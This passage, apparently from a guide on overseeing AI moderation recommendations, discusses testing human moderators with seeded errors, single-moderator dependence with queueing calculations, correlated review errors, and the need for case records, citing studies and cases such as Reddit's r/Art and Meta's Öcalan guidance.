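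Buser and colleagues also calculated how many projected items are needed to compare screeners fairly. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. A common minimum is 0.7, but researchers recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when the result has consequences for the person. Reaching 0.7 took about 100 items, and 0.9 took 357 in the first half-year of the study and more later.

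If a test has reliability *r*, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) for a test *k* times as long. Cutting a test from 100 items to 20 (*k* = 0.2) therefore lowers a reliability of 0.7 to about 0.32. So if moderators differ as little as these screeners did, 20 seeded cases are far too few to rank them. They can still reveal a sharp drop in one moderator's catch rate, because a fall from 80% to 50% is much larger than the usual differences between colleagues.

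Over the four years, the average hit rate rose above 90%, and the scores bunched together near the top. The number of items needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognize the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year, but Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy ones when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

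### Choosing test cases

#### Moderators may recognize them

Moderators who recognize a seeded case can examine it carefully and rubber-stamp everything else. If a moderator whose real catch rate has fallen to 50% recognizes 5 of the 20 seeded errors and catches all 5, the chance of an alarm drops from 87% to 50%.

Airports have this problem too. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images containing projected items, and estimated that 34% of such images looked unrealistic. In some, the projected item seemed to pass through another object. Others showed a scene no attacker would arrange, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The screeners found problems in 65% of the images where the item was projected onto loose belongings in a tray, but in only 8% of those where it was projected onto a bag.

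A test post shown without its conversation may look artificial to a moderator, so complete past cases, with the replies and account details, are probably better than newly written ones. The platform should update dates that would give a case away and choose cases the moderator has not seen. Ghanem advises treating test sets as sensitive and rotating them, since people who learn the contents can prepare for them. The platform can still tell moderators that it runs such tests and what it does with the results.

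#### More errors may change how moderators behave

Seeding makes errors more common, and people are more willing to report something they see often. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched for a letter that appeared in 10% of images. When researchers added 50 test images, all containing the letter, to 250 ordinary ones, students found it more often in the ordinary images, without more false alarms. In a second experiment with two target letters, students did not get better at finding a letter that never appeared in the test images. If a platform seeds only wrongly removed jokes, moderators may get better at spotting those but no better at spotting death threats that the AI missed.

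Using more test images may cause more false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding test images raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. In the experiment with more realistic images, people then found more targets but also reported more that weren't there.

Most platforms would need far fewer test cases than that. If a moderator decides 12,000 cases a month and 5% contain errors, adding 20 errors to the existing 600 would raise the error rate only to about 5.2%. On a forum with 100 cases and 5 errors a month, adding 20 would raise it to 21%, and moderators would no longer be working under the conditions the test was supposed to measure.

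Feedback can also change behavior. Caruso and colleagues explain that people use feedback to judge how common targets are, and describe a breast-screening experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report a target. Telling moderators only about the seeded errors they missed might therefore lead them to override more often in general. Including feedback on correct recommendations, perhaps at the end of each month, should reduce that risk.

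Immediate feedback may also mislead people. Buser and colleagues note that when the system indicates that it hasn't projected anything, screeners may wrongly assume that a bag is safe. Similarly, a moderator who overrides a recommendation and sees no message about a test might doubt a justified decision.

#### They can expose moderators to more harmful material

To test whether a moderator notices when the AI wrongly keeps a violent post, a platform has to show them a violent post. It can limit this exposure by testing mostly for wrongful removals, which only requires harmless posts. It can also use text instead of video, remove a real case from the queue for each test case it adds, and never reuse the worst material, such as images of child abuse. For that material, it could rely on blind reviews of decisions that a second person has to check anyway.

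Tests should still include some wrongly kept posts, because moderators may be better at catching one kind of error than the other. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 51% of planted false positives but only 40% of false negatives.

#### Contested rules have no agreed answer

If the people who choose the test cases get some of the answers wrong, they will penalize moderators for being right. Suppose 2 of the 20 "wrong" recommendations are correct, and a moderator rightly follows both. If that moderator catches 80% of real errors, the chance of setting off the alarm rises from 3.2% to 13%. To avoid this, the platform can have three experienced moderators judge each candidate case blind, and keep only the cases on which all three agree.

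Cases that pass this filter will tend to be easier than the average real error, and people notice large errors more often than small ones. In *EduPanel*, the experts caught 29% of planted errors that changed a rating by two points and 55% of those that changed it by four. A set of test cases should therefore include subtle errors as well as obvious ones, as long as experienced moderators agree on the answers.

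Ghanem proposes a ratio that could show whether the errors planted to test reviewers are too easy to catch. It is the rate at which a reviewer misses the AI's own errors divided by the rate at which they miss independently planted ones. If a moderator missed 10 of 20 AI errors found through blind review but only 4 of 20 planted ones, the ratio would be 2.5. The platform should then replace some of the planted errors with mistakes the AI has actually made.

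When experienced moderators disagree about a post, such as the joke with the self-directed slur, a platform can test the recommendation's influence without deciding who is right. It could show the joke to 20 moderators, recommending removal to 10 of them and recommending that the other 10 keep it. If 9 of the first 10 remove the joke and only 2 of the others do, the recommendation has determined most of the decisions. If about the same number remove it in each group, moderators are probably reaching their own conclusions, even if they disagree with one another.

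A small forum with three volunteer moderators and 100 cases a month would take about four months to encounter 20 naturally occurring errors if the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, even if someone reviewed every case a second time. The volunteers could still decide a few cases each week without seeing the AI's recommendation, and blindly review some of each other's closed cases. A sole moderator can also hide the recommendation, but has no colleague to choose test cases or point out mistakes.

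## When the process depends on one moderator

A sole moderator who examines every recommendation carefully can still fall ill, lose interest or quarrel with the forum's owner. If nobody can take over, that moderator is a single point of failure, however few cases they decide. For example, a moderator who decides five cases a month may be irreplaceable if nobody else reads the language, even on a forum that might easily replace the person who decides most of its cases.

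### Capacity, knowledge and authority

A process depends on one moderator for capacity if others could decide the cases but don't have time for them all. It depends on that moderator for knowledge if nobody else knows the language, rules or history needed to decide a case, and for authority if nobody else may make or reverse a decision.

Suppose a forum has 80 cases a day. Eight are in Polish, which only one moderator reads, and two are appeals against bans, which only the founder may decide. The forum adds three moderators, none of whom reads Polish. The other 70 cases move faster, but the Polish cases and the appeals still wait for the same two people. The founder may receive more appeals, since the new moderators will probably ban some users by mistake.

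Recruiting a second Polish reader would solve the language problem. Knowledge of old disputes is harder to pass on, particularly if moderators keep no notes on their cases or use makeshift documents, as interviews in *ModeratorHub* (Uttarapong, Wang and Wohn, 2024) found. Dependence on the founder's authority is the easiest kind to remove, because the founder only has to let someone else decide appeals, but it may also last the longest, because the founder has to be willing to do so.

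One person can easily come to hold all three roles. A volunteer who clears most of the queue learns the most about the community, and colleagues start to defer to them. In *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a study of group decisions on Reddit, a moderator of a fan fiction forum said that "whoever's the person shouldering most of the workload gets to make the calls". Software settings can't transfer the authority that comes from members' goodwill. The same moderator said senior colleagues had enough goodwill to shut down arguments that others could not.

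Listing a moderator's tasks can show what depends on that person. In *Volunteer MeFi Modding* (2024), a discussion among members of the forum MetaFilter, one member listed about 25 tasks, including deleting comments, lifting bans, training colleagues and waiving the $5 signup fee. Other members suggested letting volunteers handle reported comments while a more senior person dealt with difficult cases and personal information. That would relieve the senior person of routine work, but the forum would still need a second person who could handle the difficult cases.

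### What one absence does to a queue

Dependence for capacity is the easiest kind to calculate. If one moderator can decide a certain number of cases a day, and fewer than that arrive, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision is:

average time in days = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

This is a standard result for a queue with a single server. It assumes that cases arrive at random at a steady average rate, that decision times vary randomly around an average (following an exponential distribution), and that the moderator takes cases in order and works whenever one is waiting. Here are the results for a moderator who can decide 100 cases in an eight-hour day:

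| Cases arriving per day | Average time to a decision | Average number of open cases | Backlog after five days away | Working days needed to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 days (24 minutes) | 4 | 400 | 20 |
| 95 | 0.2 days (96 minutes) | 19 | 475 | 95 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 | 495 | 495 |

From the first row to the last, the number of cases rises by less than a quarter, but the average time becomes 20 times as long. The moderator in the last row is almost never idle, so they have little time to catch up after a busy morning. If every decision took equally long, cases would wait half as long for the moderator, but the wait would still rise steeply near full capacity. Posts that arrive overnight would wait longer than the table shows.

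The last two columns show what happens when the moderator takes a week off. At 80 cases a day, they return to 400 cases and can reduce the backlog by only 20 a day, so a five-day absence causes a month of delays. If they take the oldest cases first, a post reported on the day they return waits about four days. During that wait, threats remain visible if flagged posts stay up until someone decides, and harmless posts stay hidden if the software hides flagged posts first.

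A second moderator who works at the same speed solves this problem, because either one can handle 80 cases a day while the other is away. Even if arrivals rose to 120 a day, a five-day absence would leave only 100 cases, which the two moderators together would clear in a day and a quarter.

Appointing a second moderator doesn't guarantee that one will be available, though. For *Coordination and Collaboration* (2022), Cai and Wohn interviewed 40 volunteer moderators on Twitch, a live-streaming service. Some channels had many moderators but too few active ones. An 18-year-old described being the only moderator in a chat at 3 am and having to wait for another to appear before going to bed. Another moderator said that most of her channel's new recruits also worked for other channels and put those first.

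Some teams deliberately recruited people in other time zones. But on larger teams, many moderators said they would turn to something else once two or three others were active. A forum should therefore count the moderators working at each hour, particularly at night, rather than the names on its list.

### How concentrated the work is

*All That's Happening behind the Scenes* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022) provides the most detailed evidence on how volunteer moderators share the work. It analyzes private logs of more than three million moderation actions in 126 Reddit communities. For the 36 communities with at least ten human moderators, it calculates the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone does the same amount of work and approaches 1 if one person does everything. The index ranged from 0.47 to 0.90, with a median of 0.74. In one of the largest communities, a news forum, the busiest moderator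 did 72% of the work.

A Gini index of 0.74 means that work is divided very unequally, but not necessarily that a team relies on one person. In a team of ten, it could mean that one moderator does 84% of the work and the other nine share the rest equally. In a team of fifty, it could mean that thirteen moderators share all the work equally and the others do none. The second team could lose any one moderator without much trouble. The busiest moderator's share is therefore a better warning sign, though even the 72% figure doesn't show whether colleagues could have taken over.

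The logs also omit messages to users and discussions among moderators, and a one-second approval counts the same in them as a ban that took an hour to investigate. The researchers gathered many of the logs between June 2020 and January 2021, before the current AI tools were available. If software now handles more of the routine cases, moderators may share the remaining work more evenly, or it may fall to the one moderator who understands the hard cases.

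Forum members may not notice how much one moderator does. In half of the 126 communities, at least 43% of what human moderators did was practically invisible to outsiders. This invisible work included approving posts and banning users. If the person doing it left, members might notice only that the forum had become slower or nastier.

#### Reddit's limit on large communities

One moderator can also be a single point of failure for several communities at once. In September 2025 Reddit announced that a moderator could run at most five communities with over 100,000 visitors. TechBriefly (2025) reported that the change would affect about 0.1% of active moderators. A later announcement, reposted by Otter, a user of the forum network Lemmy, specified that the threshold referred to weekly visitors. Reddit planned to phase in the limit over six months, starting in late March 2026.

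Reddit's chief executive gave the reason in *Beyond the Front Page of the Internet*: "distinct communities require distinct leaders". Some readers doubted that replacements would be easy to find. One warned that hastily promoted moderators would do worse than those they replaced.

The limit reduces the damage one departure can do across Reddit, but it doesn't restrict how much of a single community's work one person does. The moderator who did 72% of the work on the news forum could comply with it and still do the same share. The limit also doesn't apply to small forums, where a sole moderator is most likely.

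Under the plan, some of the affected moderators could move into advisory roles, according to *Reddit makes major change to powerful mods amid r/Art drama*. This addresses the loss of knowledge, because advisers can still explain past disputes to the new team without having the power to decide future ones.

### When one person can remove everyone else

The article's title refers to events in r/Art, a Reddit community with more than 22 million members. In late 2025 its head moderator banned an artist who had told another user that prints of their work were available. The moderator treated the comment as self-promotion and removed everything the artist had posted. Members protested, and the forum was closed to new posts. The head moderator removed all the other moderators, then used an automated account to announce that the entire team would resign. The forum stayed inactive for a few days until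 a new team took over.

r/Art had a team of moderators, so it did not depend on one person for capacity. It depended on the head moderator for authority, and recruiting ten more moderators would only have given that person ten more people to remove. The other moderators probably could not have acted first. The Verge's *Reddit is trying to calm moderator fears* quotes a Reddit employee's explanation from June 2023 that only Reddit's staff can remove a community's top moderator.

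Reddit already requires a second person's consent for one drastic action. Since October 2024, moderators have needed staff approval to switch a community between public and private, according to Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2024). This also took away a means of protest that many communities had used against Reddit the year before. A forum could avoid this drawback by giving the second vote to another moderator instead of the platform. Two moderators would then have to agree to remove a colleague, close the forum or delete a member's entire history, while one could still make ordinary decisions. Two people should also have the passwords to the server and the domain name, because otherwise a volunteer who disappears could do as much damage as one who abuses the role.

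### Why a second reviewer may miss the same errors

A second moderator protects against absence but may do much less to protect against mistakes. Suppose two moderators each miss 20% of the AI's errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss 4% of the errors (0.2 × 0.2). But if both see the AI's recommendation and tend to trust it, they will often miss the same errors.

Suppose that three quarters of each moderator's misses come from trusting the shared recommendation, and that whenever one moderator wrongly trusts it, the other does too. Both then miss the same 15% of the AI's errors. Each also independently misses about 5.9% of the remaining 85%, which brings each moderator's total to 20%. Both miss the same error this way in another 0.85 × 0.059² = 0.3% of cases. In total, both miss about 15% of the AI's errors, almost four times the 4% they would both miss if they judged independently.

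The rule for combining their decisions matters too. Take moderator A from the earlier example, who caught 40 of the AI's 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations and wrongly overrode 10 correct ones. The table shows what would happen if the forum added colleagues just like A, assuming that their mistaken overrides are independent:

| Who decides | AI errors that remain | Correct recommendations overturned | Wrong final decisions |
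|---|---|---|---|
| One moderator | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Two, either can override; independent misses | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Two, either can override; mostly shared misses | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Majority of three; independent misses | 5 | 0.3 | 5.5 |
| Majority of three; mostly shared misses | 8 | 0.3 | 8 |

If either of two moderators can override the AI, adding the second makes the final decisions slightly worse, even when the two judge independently, because the forum acts on both people's mistaken overrides. Requiring a majority of three moderators works much better. But when the moderators mostly miss the same errors, nearly all of the improvement comes from preventing mistaken overrides. The panel still misses 8 of the 10 AI errors that one moderator would miss, so three careful moderators give little more protection than one to users whose harmless posts the AI wrongly recommended removing.

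The three-quarters figure is an illustration, and the real share could be much lower. It probably depends on what the reviewers see. Hiding the AI recommendation from at least one of them removes one shared influence, and hiding the first moderator's decision removes another. Other influences are easier to overlook. In March 2026 Reddit announced AI-suggested reasons for removing posts, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), and two moderators who see the same suggestion may be persuaded by it in the same way. Moderators who learned the rules from the same person may also share that person's mistakes.

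### Sending only some cases to a panel

Having three people judge every post would be too much work for most volunteer teams. Koshy and colleagues built Venire, a tool for Reddit, to find the cases where a panel would help most. They cite an audit in which two moderators who judged the same comment disagreed 23% of the time. Since one person usually decides alone, most such disagreements go unnoticed. A moderator of r/ChangeMyView, a large debating forum, told the researchers that colleagues are rarely aware of one another's decisions.

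Venire uses a language model trained on past moderation decisions to predict how each member of the team would rule on a case. It recommends a panel if it predicts that the team would not reach a 70% majority, or that at least 80% would disagree with the decision a moderator has just entered. The moderator can ignore this advice. If they start a panel, the case stays in the queue until a set number of moderators have voted, and the majority decides. Moderators can't see their colleagues' votes until they have cast their own.

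To test the idea, the researchers simulated panels using comments that several people had already judged. They used one person's judgment as the first decision. If a comment went to a panel, they added a second judgment, and a third if the first two differed. They then checked how often the result matched the majority view of everyone who had judged the comment.

On a large set of comments that people had rated for toxicity, sending just over 30% to panels worked almost as well as sending all of them. On 200 comments that crowd workers judged under r/ChangeMyView's rule against rudeness, getting a similar result required sending around 60%. At 80 cases a day, that would require at least 24 extra votes a day at the lower rate or 48 at the higher one, plus any tie-breaking votes.

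The most effective method was to choose cases where the first decision differed from the model's prediction of the majority decision. Choosing the cases most likely to divide the team did little to improve consistency, because when opinion is almost evenly split, a second and third vote are about as likely to favor one side as the other. Those cases may still be worth discussing, since they can reveal that team members understand a rule differently.

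Venire is designed to make moderation decisions more consistent, but a panel can match the majority view perfectly and still miss the AI's errors if the majority misses them too. Venire also stops moderators from being influenced by each other's votes, but it offers every voter the same prediction of what the team will think, which is another shared influence.

Six moderators tried Venire on real r/ChangeMyView cases. Three felt the predictions didn't sway their view of whether a comment should be removed, and two tried to decide before looking at them. But one said that when they were unsure and the prediction seemed certain, they would "probably just go with what the model predicts". If several panel members did that, their votes would mostly repeat the model's prediction. Koshy and colleagues did not measure how often panel members made the same errors.

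Panels may be more useful for spreading knowledge. The six moderators acted as newcomers to r/ChangeMyView, and five found Venire helpful. One explained that newcomers could do more without asking colleagues "a million questions". New moderators who can learn the team's habits this way depend less on the one veteran who knows them, though they may also learn the veteran's mistakes.

### The case for a single decider

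Some forums choose to rely on one moderator, for good reasons. A single moderator doesn't have to reconcile different readings of a rule, so similar posts are more likely to get similar decisions. One person can also act immediately. A gardening moderator told Koshy and colleagues that if an answer takes three days, "the post is gone" and the decision hardly matters. Members also know whom to ask for an explanation.

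Reaching agreement also takes effort. A moderator of a pregnancy support forum, who had a full-time job and a child, told the researchers that they didn't always agree with the other moderator but agreed enough, and that building consensus was not always worth the trouble for the moderators or the community.

These are good arguments for having one person decide each case, but it doesn't have to be the same person every time. A forum can let any of three moderators decide a case alone, put that moderator's name on the decision, and have one of the others hear any appeal. This keeps most of the speed, and members still know who is responsible. The fan fiction moderator suggested using panels in a similar way, to reverse decisions afterward without delaying them.

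The forum would lose some consistency, judging by the 23% disagreement rate. But a sole moderator who misreads a rule will misread it consistently, and nobody else will be able to notice. A forum could have one person decide what the rules mean while several people apply them, as long as someone else can take over from that person.

### Early tests for dependence on one person

The simplest measure of dependence is the share of decisions that the busiest moderator makes. Suppose that person decides 58 of a forum's 80 daily cases, or about 72%. If the others could decide all 80 when needed, the forum can manage without its busiest moderator. If they could decide only 50, a five-day absence would add 150 cases to the backlog. A high share is therefore a reason to find out how many cases the others could decide, but it doesn't prove there is a problem.

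The forum should also calculate the share for each language and each type of decision, such as bans and appeals. Four moderators may each make a quarter of all decisions while one of them handles every case in Polish. A share based on only a few decisions can be misleading. If two equally active moderators decide appeals, there is a 25% chance that one of them will happen to decide all of the first three, but only a 0.2% chance that one will decide all of the first ten.

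The age of the oldest open case can reveal problems that the average decision time misses. Forums usually calculate that average from closed cases, so it doesn't include a Polish post that nobody has been able to judge for two weeks. In the queue model, the share of cases that take longer than *t* days is e^(−(capacity − arrivals) × *t*). With a capacity of 100 cases a day and 80 arrivals, only about one case in 22,000 should take more than half a working day, so a case that old deserves attention. With 95 arrivals, 8% of cases would normally take that long. A platform that puts urgent cases first should check the oldest case at each level of urgency, because minor cases will wait longer even when nothing is wrong.

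A planned absence shows what would happen if a particular moderator left, which neither measure does. The moderator stays away from the forum for a day or two and answers no questions. For every case the other moderators can't decide, they write down whether they lacked the time, the knowledge or the permission. If they leave 30 cases undecided, 25 of them for lack of time, the forum needs more moderators, but if 25 were waiting for someone with permission to lift a ban, the forum needs to change who has that permission.

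A short planned absence causes little disruption. At 80 cases a day, one day away would leave a backlog that the moderator could clear in four days, even if nobody else could decide anything. The moderator should stay reachable for emergencies such as a threat of violence, but the others should record every call, because each one shows something they could not handle alone. The test should include a busy evening or weekend, since a quiet day may not produce any hard cases. It will still miss rare tasks, such as renewing the domain name, so the forum needs a written list of those.

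When a forum's only moderator is away, the review queue stops, so the forum can decide in advance what should happen to posts in the meantime. One MetaFilter member suggested automatically hiding a comment after a certain number of reports until a moderator could review it. That would limit the harm from threats and spam, but a group of hostile members could use it to silence someone, who would have nobody to appeal to until the moderator came back.

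## When moderators rely on memory in place of records

Three moderators who can stand in for one another may still lose track of their forum's past if none of them writes anything down. Moderators rely on memory in place of records when a decision depends on a fact about an earlier case, a user or a rule, and that fact exists only in someone's memory. The fact might be that a user received a warning in March, that the team once agreed to allow a certain joke, or that the ban on advertising has an exception for charity sales.

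A team can check for this failure by asking what would happen if a moderator forgot a warning or an exception overnight. If the moderator could look it up, the forum has a record. If they would have to ask a colleague, the forum depends on that colleague's memory. If nobody remembers, the team will decide the next case as if it had never existed, probably without noticing.

### What records can and cannot replace

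Some of what a moderator knows is expertise, which doesn't belong in a record because writing it down doesn't pass it on. Someone who has read a community's posts for ten years can often tell friendly teasing from the start of a feud, but a note like "this sounds hostile" doesn't give a colleague enough to make the same judgment. Facts do belong in a record, because a short note like "Warned on March 3 and May 9" gives a competent colleague everything they need.

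Some of what a moderator knows can be only partly recorded. For example, a moderator may know that two regular members have insulted each other affectionately for years. A colleague could use that fact if someone wrote it down, but would still have to judge whether a new insult went too far.

An action log, which many services keep automatically, is not enough either. It might show that moderator B banned a user at 9:40 pm on June 14, but not what the user had posted, what the AI recommended or why B thought a ban was right. A forum with a complete action log can still rely on memory for most of what a later moderator would want to know.

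### What a case record needs

A useful case record for the self-deprecating joke with the slur would contain the joke and the comment it replied to, the AI recommendation ("remove: hate speech"), the decision to keep the post, and the rule as worded that day. It would also contain the moderator's name, the time and a reason, such as "The author is talking about their own group, as their previous comment shows."

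| Item | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The content as it stood, with its context | Someone else can judge the case again after the author edits or deletes the post |
| The recommendation shown | The platform can calculate agreement and catch rates, even after it updates the AI |
| The decision | Moderators can count a user's earlier offenses |
| The rule, and its wording at the time | The platform can find every affected case if it misapplied or changed the rule |
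| The reason | A colleague can tell which differences between two cases matter |
| Who decided | The platform can link errors to a moderator and ask that person about them |
| When | Old offenses can expire, and the platform can tell which rule and AI version applied |

Software can fill in almost all of the record, but the reason for the decision takes effort to write. It helps only if it includes the fact that decided the case. "Not hate speech" just repeats the decision, but from "The author is talking about their own group," a colleague can see that the same joke about someone else's group might have to be removed.

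Saving the content matters because it may not be there later. In *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) studied how Reddit moderators handle ban appeals. Moderators wanted to check a banned user's past behavior, but Reddit lets users delete their old contributions, and moderators can no longer see them after that.

#### Discord's audit log

Discord, a chat service on which volunteers run communities called servers, keeps a log that contains some of these items. According to Discord's *Audit Logs Resource*, an entry can identify who acted, the type of action and the member or object affected, and can include an optional reason of up to 512 characters. When a moderator deletes a message, the entry has fields for the channel and the number of messages deleted, but not for their text.

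When Discord's automated filter blocks a message, the audit log entry can include the name of the filter rule. The entry for a moderator's own deletion has no such field, so the rule appears only if the moderator mentions it in the reason. Discord also merges some entries, according to its October 2026 *Change Log*, so the number of entries may not match the number of actions.

Discord also keeps log entries for only 45 days. Suppose a server bans members for their third offense, and one member breaks a rule every 30 days. By the third offense, the first is 60 days old and no longer in the log. A moderator who relied on the log would never see more than one earlier offense, and so would never ban this member.

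Discord's log used to contain even less. *Challenges and Adaptations to Technological Change in Online Communities* (Kiene, 2020) reports interviews with 14 moderators in early 2019. At that time, the log did not record why a moderator had punished someone, and moderators of large servers found it hard to enforce rules consistently. Some teams used bots to keep their own records. When a moderator typed a command to warn a member and gave a reason, the bot saved the warning and the reason in a private channel. Another command listed the member's earlier warnings. Some bots also saved messages that members had deleted. Moderators of small servers had few complaints about Discord's own tools. On one server with about 1,100 members, they had to remove someone only two or three times a month.

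Using a bot doesn't guarantee that moderators will record their reasons. The sample code in *Mod log*, part of the documentation for the open-source Red-DiscordBot, lets a moderator ban someone and leave the reason blank. Moderators probably do this most often on busy nights, when each case is also hardest to remember later.

### How memory misleads

Moderators can misremember something and still be confident about it, so they may be less likely to look it up than if they had simply forgotten it.

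Striking cases are easier to recall than ordinary ones, which makes them seem more common. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) played people lists of names, each with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of 99 people asked which sex had more names, 80 wrongly chose the one with the famous names. Similarly, a moderator may remember two spectacular fights about politics, forget two hundred calm discussions, and conclude that political threads always go wrong.

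People also forget where a memory came from. In *Becoming Famous Overnight*, Jacoby, Kelley and colleagues (1989) showed people the names of unknown individuals. A day later, participants were more likely to mistake these names for famous ones than they were unknown names they hadn't seen before. The names felt familiar, and people had forgotten why. A moderator might likewise recognize a username from several unfounded reports, forget why it is familiar, and mistake an innocent member for a repeat offender.

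People tend to remember their past views as closer to their present ones than they were. *Stability and Change in Political Attitudes* (Markus, 1986) compared the political views Americans expressed in 1973 with what they remembered of those views in 1982. Their memories were closer to their 1982 views than to what they had said in 1973. A moderator who has slowly become stricter may sincerely believe they have always removed a kind of joke they used to allow.

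These experiments did not involve moderators, but there is evidence that judgments about content are unstable too. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability in Hate Speech Labelling* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) reports that people who labeled the same texts for hate speech on two occasions agreed with their own earlier labels less often than labeling projects usually assume.

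Even a moderately inconsistent moderator will often treat identical borderline posts differently. Suppose a moderator removes a certain kind of joke 70% of the time, depending on their mood or what they have just read. Two identical jokes would then get different outcomes 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), though the moderator might remember following a clear policy. Some of the disagreement between moderators may therefore come from each moderator's own inconsistency. More discussion among colleagues would not necessarily reduce this inconsistency, but looking up how the team decided the last such joke might.

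### Three strikes from memory

Many forums punish repeat offenders more severely, so their moderators need to know what each user did before. One Reddit moderator told Atreja and colleagues that most of their bans were "three strikes and you're out kind of bans". The moderator's team kept notes on users' accounts for this purpose.

Suppose a team keeps no notes and has a 70% chance of remembering each earlier strike. When a user commits a third offense, the team remembers both earlier ones only 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so about half of the users who should be banned stay. If the chance of remembering each strike is the same at the fourth offense, 11% of users will stay even after that.

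Dividing the work makes this worse unless moderators talk to one another. If three moderators share cases at random, the one who handles the third offense has a one in nine chance of having handled the first two. Relying on their own memory, that moderator would recall both about 5% of the time.

Moderators can also remember strikes that never happened. If a user has one real strike and the moderator has a 5% chance of falsely remembering another, about 35 of every 1,000 such users would be wrongly banned at their second offense (0.7 × 0.05 = 3.5%). Users with memorable names or unpopular opinions may be most at risk.

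Incomplete records cause the same problem as incomplete memories. If moderators write down 70% of strikes, a colleague who looks them up will again find both strikes in only 49% of cases. For the colleague to find both 90% of the time, moderators would have to write down about 95% of strikes. The moderator in the *AppealMod* study considered it "a good sign" when an old account had no notes. That makes sense if the team nearly always writes notes, but otherwise the lack of notes may only mean that nobody recorded the account's strikes.

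Unrecorded strikes can also mislead the AI. A moderator might ban someone for a mild insult because they remember two serious ones from the same person. If the platform trains its AI on that decision without a record of the earlier insults, the AI may learn to recommend bans for mild insults.

### What Reddit moderators look up, and whom they ask

Moderators often need information that their queue doesn't show. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 Reddit moderators who together moderated more than 400 communities. Over 84% said they at least sometimes leave the queue to find more context for a report. They most often looked for the surrounding conversation, but also checked the user's history and what moderators had done in earlier cases.

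The percentage covers context of every kind, so it doesn't show how often moderators were looking for past decisions. But Lambert, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Ps and Qs*, note that the queue includes little of a user's history, which moderators need to make informed decisions. Newer versions of the queue have a panel with some of this history and a way to leave notes for colleagues. Moderators who used those versions still left the queue to look for the same kinds of information.

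In the survey, 58% of moderators said they consult colleagues while reviewing reports, and 38% said they do not. Neither answer shows whether a team relies on memory. A moderator may ask a colleague for a second opinion, which no record could replace, or for a fact that should have been recorded. One respondent's team did both, using Discord or notes to ask for opinions and for "context from past mod actions". Moderators who don't consult colleagues may have good records, or may be relying on their own memories.

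Even where records exist, they can be hard to use. One respondent complained that Reddit's log can contain three entries for the same post, which made it hard to tell whether someone was a repeat offender. A hurried moderator might count one offense as three. Other teams settled conflicting decisions in a Discord chat, where the reasons may be hard to find a year later.

Bajpai and Chandrasekharan contacted only communities with at least two human moderators, and found them through forums where moderators discuss their work. Their results therefore provide little evidence about people who moderate alone. A sole moderator has no colleague to ask and may see less need to write notes, since no one else would read them.

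### How Meta lost one of its own rules

Large companies can also lose track of their past. In January 2021, an Instagram user in the United States posted a picture of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), and called for discussion of his solitary confinement in Turkey. The post did not call for his release or endorse violence. Meta, then called Facebook, classed Öcalan and the PKK as dangerous and banned expressions of support for them. Its software flagged the post, a moderator removed it, and a second moderator upheld the removal.

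The user appealed to the Oversight Board. While preparing its response, Meta found guidance it had written in 2017 that allowed posts like this one, partly because of concern about Öcalan's imprisonment. According to the Oversight Board's *Öcalan's isolation*, Meta had failed to transfer the guidance to a new review system in 2018 and had not shared it within its policy team. The guidance remained in an annex to the training materials, where moderators were unlikely to find it. Meta restored the post in April 2021.

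The rule existed in writing, so this was a lost record more than a case of relying on memory. But the effect was much the same, because moderators could apply the exception only if they happened to know about it. The second moderator's review did not protect against the error, since neither moderator was likely to know of the exception. The error lasted three years, and the Oversight Board found that Meta learned of it only because of this user's appeal. Keeping the exception secret made the error more likely to go unnoticed, because users could not point out a mistake in applying a rule they had never seen.

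Meta told the board that it was "not technically feasible" to determine how many posts it had removed while the guidance was missing. It did not measure error rates for individual rules within its policy on dangerous people and organizations, or for exceptions that existed only in internal guidance. If Meta had recorded a specific reason for each removal, such as "calls for better prison conditions for a listed person", it could have found and restored the affected posts.

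In *Case regarding the support of Abdullah Ӧcalan, founder of the PKK* (2021), Meta promised to restore the guidance within two weeks, train its moderators on it and check by the end of the year whether any other guidance was missing. It declined to remove past mistakes from the data used to train its software. Moderators answer set questions about each post, and those answers train the software. The lost guidance was not among the questions, so Meta concluded that its absence had not affected the software.

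That conclusion is doubtful because a moderator who didn't know about the exception could answer the questions as if a permitted post broke the rules, and the software would learn from those answers. There may have been too few such posts to matter, but Meta had already said it could not count them.

### What European law requires platforms to record

When a service restricts a post or account, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires it to give the user a statement of reasons. The statement must cite the law or term of service behind the decision, explain why it applies, and state the facts relied on, any use of automation and how the user can contest the decision. The explanation must be as precise as is reasonably possible. Article 24 requires online platforms to leave personal data out of the copies of these statements that they send to the European Commission's public database.

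If a platform bans someone for a third offense, the earlier offenses are presumably among the facts it must state, so it needs a record of them. Article 23 also requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post clearly illegal content, after a warning. When deciding whether to suspend a user, the platform must consider how many such posts the user made in a given period and what share of the user's posts these were, which no moderator could work out from memory.

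These duties fall well short of requiring a full case record. A platform doesn't have to write a statement when a moderator overrides the AI and keeps a post up, so one of the decisions most worth learning from is left unexplained. When a statement is required, it doesn't have to identify the moderator or include the AI's recommendation. A platform can also use the same wording for thousands of similar cases, which may tell users which rule applied but won't help a moderator understand why a particular joke was different.

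A moderator can't use the public database to look up a user's earlier offenses, because it must not contain personal data. The DSA also exempts most micro and small companies from the database requirement, although Article 17 still applies to small hosting services. A hobby forum that makes no money may fall outside the DSA altogether, because the law covers services normally provided for payment.

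### Objections to keeping records

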